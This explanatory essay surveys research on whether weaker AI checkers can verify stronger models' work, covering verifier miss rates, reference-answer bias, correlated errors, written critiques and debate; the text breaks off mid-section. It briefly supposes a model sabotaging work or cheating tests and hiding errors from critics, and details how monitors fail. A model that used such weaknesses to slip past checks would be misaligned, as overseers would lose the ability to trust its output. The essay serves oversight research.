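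## Can a small model tell when a larger model is wrong?

Developers often have one language model check another, because people cannot read everything a model writes. A small checker costs less to run. If the producer is the most capable model available, the checker can't be more capable and will often be weaker. A weaker checker is useful only if it can recognise a right answer it could not have found itself.

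### Learning to check without learning to solve

For at least one kind of task, a model can recognise correct solutions that it can't produce. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but confirming one only requires checking that each point on the route is connected to the next. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to tell valid cycles from invalid ones. Each example described a network and gave two orderings of its points, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new examples, the trained model scored the valid cycle higher 99.3 per cent of the time, but it never produced a valid cycle itself, even for the networks it had trained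 on.

The result is surprising because the score depended on how likely the model was to write the answer. If π₀ is the probability that the model writes an answer *y* before training and π is the probability afterwards, the score is

*r*(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where β is a fixed positive number. Training therefore makes correct answers more probable, and one might expect the model to become good at producing them. Razin and colleagues prove that it need not. A model can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A model that used to write a correct cycle once in a billion attempts could then rank every pair perfectly and still succeed less than three times in a billion.

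Most answers from a conversational model don't contain proof that they are correct, as a Hamiltonian cycle does. In the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, the model also only had to pick the better of two answers, which is easier than deciding whether a single answer is right. In other experiments, Razin and colleagues found that models scoring answers this way depend heavily on the exact words. These models usually judged paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than models with a separate scoring component.

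### Miss rates and the capability gap

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested checkers on answers without certificates. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters as both producers and checkers. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in words. Each checker read a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict without seeing the correct answer.

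The miss rate depended strongly on which model had made the error. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 per cent of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from problems that every producer had got wrong at least once, so harder problems alone do not explain the difference. Qwen3-32B is better at mathematics than its checker despite having 32 billion parameters to the checker's 72 billion, so size is a poor measure of the capability gap.

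One problem shows why stronger producers' errors are harder to catch. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then contradicted itself by adding the odd sums too, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction and worked out the correct answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 but made no other mistake, and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's.

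An automated review of nearly 100,000 wrong answers likewise found that those from stronger producers less often contained contradictions or basic mistakes, or lacked a final answer. Two checkers that reason at length before deciding also missed more errors from stronger producers.

A more capable checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues scored checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 0.5. On medium problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved 20 to 30 per cent of the time on average, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7, although Qwen3-32B could solve about 60 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 per cent. On the easiest problems,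 Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve almost everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which makes checking as hard as producing. It also causes false alarms when the checker's own solution is wrong. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39 per cent of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

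A checker can still make a weak producer much more useful. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points. With strong producers, filtering by GPT-4o or by the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B improved accuracy by at most about 10 points.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on proofs for problems from recent mathematical olympiads. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions with a total of 1,860 steps. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours grading the steps and judged 780 of them wrong. The table shows how some of the 29 checkers did on the same steps.

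| Checker | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 43% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 2% |

Llama-3.3-70B accepted nearly every step. Before any checking, 42 per cent of the steps were wrong. After checking, 40 per cent of the steps that Llama accepted were wrong, compared with 14 per cent of those that GPT-5 accepted. Size was again a poor guide to how well a model caught errors, since gpt-oss-20B caught far more than Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B.

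The annotators also marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier wrong step. A checker that misses one mistake may then accept several wrong steps that follow from it, so the miss rates may count one oversight several times. But finding the first wrong step was also hard. GPT-5 identified it in 63 per cent of the flawed solutions and Llama-3.3-70B in about 1 per cent.

Pandit and colleagues also found that when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded their own solutions, they usually graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers conclude that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best producers. But this comparison is a weak test, because a checker that accepts every step grades as many steps correctly as the producer wrote correctly. To do better, a checker only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

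Newer models outperform all the models in these two studies, so the miss rates are out of date. A 2026 experiment with newer producers suggests weaker checkers still have the same difficulty.

### Eight checkers on physics solutions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI models. The models wrote their 237 solutions in numbered steps. Two AI models looked for the first false step in every solution, and physicists did the same for 174 of them. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

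In the final labels, 130 solutions had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. The labels are uncertain, because the physicists and the AI models agreed only 79 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one about half the time.

Eight models then checked the solutions without seeing the correct answers.

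| Checker | Flawed solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 3% | 92% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 62% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 26% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 46% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 16% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | 10% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 18% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27% | 4% | 0.844 |

Only Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the producers, did well. Kimi K3 might have done better if Yeadon and colleagues had not limited reasoning time to save money. The weakest checkers in the olympiad test accepted almost every step, but in this test DeepSeek-V4 Flash rejected almost every solution. It therefore had the lowest miss rate, even though it told sound solutions from flawed ones hardly better than chance. Before checking, 45 per cent of the solutions were flawed.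 Keeping only the solutions that Qwen2.5-72B accepted would have reduced that share to 42 per cent, and keeping only those that Fable 5 accepted would have reduced it to about 19 per cent.

A checker that reviews reasoning while a model is still working can't wait for the final answer. When the checkers saw the solutions one step at a time, their average miss rate rose from 38 to 42 per cent. Weaker checkers also raised many false alarms, because each step gave them another chance to flag an error.

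### What a reference answer adds

Researchers who test AI checkers often give them the correct answer. When Yeadon and colleagues did this, they told the checkers the answer was known to be correct and warned that a solution could reach it through faulty reasoning. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796.

This improvement is weak evidence that the checkers can follow an argument. A program that rejected every solution with the wrong final answer would score 0.888, because it would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and reject no sound ones. Qwen3-32B had been close to guessing without the reference answer, but with it caught 96 per cent of the solutions with a wrong final answer, almost as many as Fable 5's 99 per cent.

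Giving checkers the reference answer cut their average miss rate by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite an error, the miss rate rose by 8 points (95% CI −3 to +20). The reference answer may have made checkers worse at finding these errors or made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

Most of these 24 errors were harmless. Eight were in an abandoned line of thought or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that did not change the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, part of the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is added to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity.

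A checker that misses harmless slips may still be good enough for someone who only needs the answer. But an AI system might deliberately produce an acceptable result by unacceptable means, such as cheating on a test, and comparing the result with a reference would not reveal this. Yeadon and colleagues point out that they studied ordinary mistakes that nobody had designed to escape notice, so their figures do not measure how often a checker would miss sabotage.

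They then tested how much the reference answer sways a checker's judgement of the reasoning. For 82 of the solutions with a wrong answer, they left the text unchanged but gave the solution's own wrong answer as the reference, again described as known to be correct. Across seven checkers (all except Kimi K3), the average rejection rate for these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when the checkers had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no reference answer.

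In 177 cases, a checker with no reference answer correctly identified the first error in a solution. It accepted the same solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one. A wrong reference could therefore make a checker approve an argument whose flaw it had found without one.

The reverse happened when Yeadon and colleagues took 50 sound solutions and gave checkers a wrong answer from another model as the reference. The share of solutions that checkers rejected rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 per cent of the new rejections, the checker reported an error in a middle step of the reasoning, although that step was correct by the reference standard. A detailed explanation of an error is therefore weak evidence that the error exists if the checker has already judged the answer wrong.

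Stronger checkers were not better protected against the false reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 16 per cent of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference and 73 per cent when it had the false one. Fable 5 went from 17 to 81 per cent, and Qwen2.5-72B, a much weaker checker, went from 63 to 88 per cent. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, experienced radiologists resisted deliberately wrong suggestions better than beginners did.

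The checkers' behaviour is partly reasonable. If the reference is correct, a solution that reaches a different answer must contain an error, and one that reaches the same answer is more likely to be sound. But of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

Checkers located errors somewhat better when they gave a verdict first and then saw the true answer. They identified the first false step in 42 per cent of flawed solutions, compared with 38 per cent when they had the true answer from the start and 26 per cent when they never saw it. But they still often missed faulty reasoning when the final answer was correct. After seeing the true answer, they rejected 94 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously accepted, but only 18 per cent of those with a correct answer and an error.

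### Errors that models share

Using several checkers helps only if they miss different errors, and language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard's data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they differed in both.

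Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Choosing a checker from another company may help, but these results suggest it will help less as models improve.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are worse at checking their own or related models' work. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which checking worked particularly well when the checker and producer came from different model families. In the olympiad test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors, but GPT-5 also caught Gemini's errors less often than its own. In the physics experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its own solutions and Fable 5 checked those of Opus 4.7, a model from the same company. Neither checker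 was consistently better or worse at finding errors in these solutions than in others, but the samples were too small to reveal a difference of less than about 20 percentage points.

Asking the same model repeatedly does not provide independent checks either. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B make up to 16 quick attempts at grading each step and took the majority vote, which was barely better than a single attempt. Letting the model reason for longer helped much more. The researchers suggest this is because steps have to be checked in order. Another possible reason is that the quick attempts mostly missed the same errors, which a majority vote cannot catch.

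*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Weaver. A producer writes many answers to a question, small judges and reward models score each one, and Weaver picks the answer with the best combined score, giving more weight to better checkers. With Llama-3.3-70B as the producer and no checker larger than 70 billion parameters, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model, scored 86.7 per cent.

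Weaver estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often the checkers agree, so it can set their weights without many labelled answers. Suppose two checkers are each right with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 68 per cent of the time and are better than chance, *p* must be 0.8. This calculation doesn't require knowing which verdicts were right. But if both always make the same mistakes, they agree every time, and the formula gives *p* = 1 however often they are wrong. Shared errors therefore get past both checkers and also make this simple estimate of their accuracy too high.

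Weaver's success also depends on the producer, because the method can find a correct answer only if the producer has written one. Weaver ranks the answers and does not have to decide whether any of them is safe to accept, so its good results do not show that a group of weak checkers could reliably reject the errors of a much stronger model.

### Findings left out of a narrow report

Some errors come from the producer's instructions and have little to do with its ability. Kwan Soo Shin of PolymathMinds Lab in South Korea studied one such case in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each described a lung nodule, which the model had to assess, and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung.

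When asked to report all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8 per cent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. When told to report only the nodule, none of the four mentioned the dangerous finding. In that last case they were following the instruction, but a doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule would presumably still want to hear about a life-threatening condition.

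The same effect appeared with images. Shin added a star or a faint disc to pictures of the chest and asked the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always mentioned it when asked to describe everything it saw. Across the seven models in the whole study, the effect ranged from minimal to complete. One leading model usually reported the danger despite the narrow instruction.

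In a further test with 24 scenarios, a separate critic with an open-ended instruction restored every finding the producers had left out. Even with 24 out of 24 omissions caught, the critic's true miss rate could be as high as about 12 per cent. The result is still encouraging, because the producers had shown that they could report such findings when asked. A critic may therefore not need to be more capable than the producer to catch this kind of omission, as long as it looks at the whole case and has a broader instruction.

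## Do written critiques help a weaker checker?

In Shin's test, the critic restored omitted findings, which also showed the reader what to look at. A bare verdict of "wrong" helps a weak checker little, because the verdict may be as hard to judge as the answer itself. A written critique names a specific flaw, so the checker only has to confirm that flaw, as in Christiano's proposal for finding security flaws.

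*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Someone asks ChatGPT for a function that opens only files inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code accepts every path that starts with the characters `/safedir`, which looks sensible. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code, points out that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. The path `/safedir2/secrets.txt` confirms this, since it starts with the right characters but leads to a different folder.

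CriticGPT also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the request never mentioned writing to them. The checker has to consider this criticism too before dismissing it. Critiques therefore help a weaker checker only if the critic finds the serious flaws and the checker can tell them from spurious ones.

### Planted flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) tested whether critiques help people judge summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a model wrote that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

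In the main test, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had planted in each. Other people then listed all the flaws they could find, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. Those working alone found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time, and those with critiques found it 45 per cent of the time. Both groups took about the same time. The summary writers considered about the same share of objections valid in both groups (73 per cent without critiques and 71 per cent with them), so the critiques had not simply led people to raise more bad objections.

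The critiques reduced the miss rate from 73 to 55 per cent, but the people checking the summaries were already capable of the task. They could judge a summary in about ten minutes at most, and were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. The critiques may mainly have drawn their attention to passages they would otherwise have skipped, which is easier than helping people judge work they could not judge even with unlimited time.

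### Flaws that a model cannot explain

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model produces answers, judges them and explains their flaws. The model writes two answers to the same question, and their average quality measures how well it produces answers. To test judging, the researchers have the model pick the answer it considers less likely to be flawed. To test explaining, they have it write a critique of each answer. A person then rates how serious each flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is chosen. If the model judges or explains well, the chosen answers will be better than the average of the two.

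Models were better at judging answers than at producing them, except on tasks they could not do at all. On summaries and logic puzzles, they were also better at judging answers than at explaining what was wrong with them, which suggests that they could sometimes tell an answer was poor without naming a flaw that a person would accept. For summaries, the gap between judging and explaining was about the same in more capable models. On addition and reading comprehension, the models' critiques indicated the quality of an answer more reliably than their judgments did.

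A model might judge a summary accurately without noticing any specific flaw, for instance by recognising the style of a writer whose summaries are usually poor. A person who sees only the critiques still misses some of what the model can detect, so a low score could be a reason to examine an answer more closely even without a convincing critique.

Some critiques are also no easier to check than the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to address climate change. Judging it may raise complex economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions. The health workers in Kano had a similar problem with the model's advice.

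### Bugs inserted into code

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques mentioned it. OpenAI then used the ratings to train CriticGPT, much as it had trained ChatGPT.

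McAleese and colleagues compared the models with contractors who reviewed the same code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. They caught the fewest inserted bugs, an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught many more, and CriticGPT caught the most. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers think the main reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, though they sometimes also didn't know a particular software library.

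The advantage was smaller for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63 per cent of comparisons. The test included only bugs that a person had already caught, so it could not show whether CriticGPT finds the ones that people miss.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT, but both models did so far more often than people. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as complete as the originals and contained fewer false or trivial claims, though still more than critiques people wrote on their own. Raters preferred these joint critiques to those of unassisted contractors in 60 per cent of comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), contractors sometimes rated answers wrongly after seeing an invented bug, much as radiologists sometimes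 followed wrong suggestions.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second rater looked at the answer together with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers. The fourfold difference does not measure how much critiques improved raters' ability to find errors, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and some raters may have deferred to it.

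Critiques did not significantly help people check the hardest code. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, only one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. OpenAI had to sample many attempts from ChatGPT to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs. Of these tests, this one is the closest to the case of a producer that outperforms its critic, though it used an early critic and newer models may do better.

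### Automated code review in daily use

OpenAI now has a model review every code change its engineers propose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that engineers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the model's comments. By October 2025, the system was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

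The designers deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms. In their experience, developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and a tool that nobody uses catches nothing. They want each comment to be worth the reader's time, which they calculate as

value = *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the further damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If fixing the bug now would save an hour, the comment is worth making whenever *p* is above about 0.21. If fixing it would save only 4 minutes, the comment is never worth making, even if it is certainly right.

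When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run programs, it caught more of the serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

The share of comments that lead to a change only roughly measures how often the reviewer is right, because an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

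The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors acted on 46 per cent of these comments, and on 53 per cent of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The difference could mean that the reviewer is right less often about Codex's code, or that people are less willing to revise code they did not write.

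In a further test, the reviewer had to find bugs that people had already confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports the claim that checking can take less effort than producing. When it had less computation, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on people's code. The test is weak evidence about the miss rate. The bugs came from comments by an earlier review model, so the test left out any that both models would miss. Codex and the reviewer are also the same underlying model, so the reviewer is not a weaker critic and may share Codex's blind spots.

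### Weak critics and strong revisers

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the critic really is weaker than the producer. A strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model might only suggest that a condition is missing or that the strong model should check a special case. It does not have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right.

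Jin and colleagues first tried this on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 43 (71.7 per cent) on its own. After revising its answers with critiques from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 40 per cent, it solved 45 (75 per cent). A gain of two problems could easily be due to chance. When Qwen3-8B had two or four attempts at each problem and only one had to succeed, the critiques made no difference.

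With critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5 to 52 per cent on difficult science questions.

To see whether critique quality mattered, Jin and colleagues also used a single critique for all of Phi-4's attempts at a question. In one version, they chose the critique at random. In another, they chose one that had led Phi-4 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, if there was such a critique. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts succeeded.

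| | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 without critiques | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| Revision with a separate critique for each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| Revision with one random critique | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| Revision with one harmful critique | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On science questions, Phi-4 did worse with harmful critiques than with none. On instruction-following tasks, harmful critiques removed only about a quarter of the gain, and a random critique did almost as well as separate ones. This suggests that much of the improvement came from rereading the instructions and trying again.

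The experiment did not test Phi-4 revising its answers without a critique, so we can't tell how much the critiques added. In the older experiments with summaries, large models improved their answers even when they revised without a critique. Revising without critiques may even have worked better when the models could choose the best of several revisions.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer without a critique as they would have answered with one. They kept a critique for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. On instructions, average accuracy rose from 61.6 per cent to a peak of 68.7 per cent. On science questions, it rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent but fell to 39.3 per cent by the end of training. The filter requires a reliable way to tell which revised answers are correct, so this method does not show how to supervise a model on questions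 where nobody has one.

Weak critics may therefore help a strong model do better work, but this does not yet help a weaker checker decide what to accept. After revision, Qwen3-8B still got 15 of the 60 competition problems wrong, and the critiques did not show which. The strong model also made all the repairs, so if it had hidden an error on purpose, it could have ignored any critique that pointed out the error.

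### When a critic finds nothing

Other flaws may remain no matter how many reported flaws a checker confirms. The value of a clean review depends on how often the critic and the person using it miss flaws. Suppose half of all summaries contain a flaw like those that Saunders and colleagues planted, and that reviewers never object to a sound summary. If reviewers find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 50 to 42 per cent without critiques and to 35 per cent with them. Critiques help, but a 35 per cent chance of a flaw is still too high to justify trusting the summary.

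The best reply to this objection is that developers can measure a critic's miss rate by inserting errors, as OpenAI did. If a critic caught nearly all of a large, realistic set of inserted errors, its clean reviews would be much more informative. But in training, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. One version caught more inserted bugs than ChatGPT, yet its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less complete, so a developer who looked only at the inserted bugs would have overestimated how much the training had helped.

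Inserted bugs can also make a critic look worse than it is. OpenAI asked contractors to check that the critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs that look more like a model's natural errors. They also note that their work did not cover complex bugs spread across many lines of a program, which may be hard to point out in a single comment.

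A critic can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. Most existing research measures only whether the verdict is right, so a critic that rejected a bad proof because of an error it had invented would get full credit. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores separately whether a model rejects a flawed solution and whether it names the error that an expert identified. Its collection covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and some of the errors are deliberate. It focuses on errors that make the final answer wrong, so a good score is only weak evidence of how well a critic detects bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

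Some bugs surface only after a review has found nothing wrong, much as interval cancers appear after a clear screening. They include kinds that nobody thought to insert in a test. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer of OpenAI's accepted code changes now need later repairs, but they give no figures. Even a careful count would include only bugs that someone eventually noticed, so it would miss a security hole that no one had found or that an attacker was quietly using.

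## Can a weaker judge rely on a debate between stronger models?

A critique can itself be wrong, and a weak checker may not notice. Someone could then criticise the critique, and someone else could answer that criticism. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this exchange into a game between two equally strong models. Both models answer the same question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A person judges which model gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

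Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objections until they reach a claim the judge can settle, in this case how long a passport takes, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and climates.

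The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and models that train by debating copies of themselves should learn it. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

### Narrowing a dispute to one line

Their optimism comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a limited checker questions a powerful prover it does not trust. The warhead test works this way, with the inspector's random choices as the questions. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that a fast checker can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by asking the prover well-chosen random questions. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. It includes all of NP and, most computer scientists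 believe, much more.

Irving and colleagues point out that debate reaches the same class by using an opponent instead of random questions. A judge who checks one model's evidence can settle questions in NP. If a second model may reply, the first wins only if it can make a statement *x* that the judge still accepts after every possible reply *y*. Each further round of statement and reply lets the judge settle harder questions.

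They illustrate this by counting prime numbers. As a small example, suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. At each turn, Alice has to split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob challenges one of the counts.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
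| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 57 |

Alice now has to claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 = 3 × 19, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the false count elsewhere, but two true counts can't add up to a false total, so every split of a false total contains a false count that Bob can challenge. If Alice had told the truth from the start, no challenge would have worked. Six challenges are enough for 64 numbers, and 30 are enough for a billion. The judge only has to add two numbers at each step and test one number at the end.

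The argument assumes that the judge gets these small steps right. People often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worry that no reply would persuade a judge who starts out believing a false statement. The argument also assumes that Bob is as capable as Alice, because Bob has to know which half is wrong, and that the two don't cooperate to fool the judge. Finally, the question must split into parts whose answers the judge can combine. Counts can be added, but it is less clear how to combine several kinds of weak evidence.

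In the original scheme, the honest model might also need an impossibly long calculation to find the right challenge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the number of steps the honest model needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, even if the dishonest model uses exponentially many.

### Judges who lack information

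In most early experiments, the judge lacked a document or an image that the debaters could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges could not read the story but were otherwise about as capable as the debaters. In a comparison setup called consultancy, some judges instead questioned a single model, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

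| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keep the most convincing one. Model judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive.

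The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that really appeared in it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The experiment shows that debate can bring the right passage to a judge's attention, but a judge who lacks skill may already have all the evidence and not know what follows from it.

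### Judges who lack skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. When only the debaters had the relevant article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

Debate helped little or not at all on mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the small model Gemma 7B did worse. Debate still beat consultancy on every set of questions, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

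A fairer comparison lets the model choose which answer to defend. Judges were much more likely to notice a wrong choice in a debate than in a consultancy, but they were also somewhat more likely to reject a correct one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran a similar test with newer models. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. One copy of the stronger model wrote and defended an answer, and another copy said whether it agreed and why. The last column of the table shows how much the second copy improved the judge's score, which is the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

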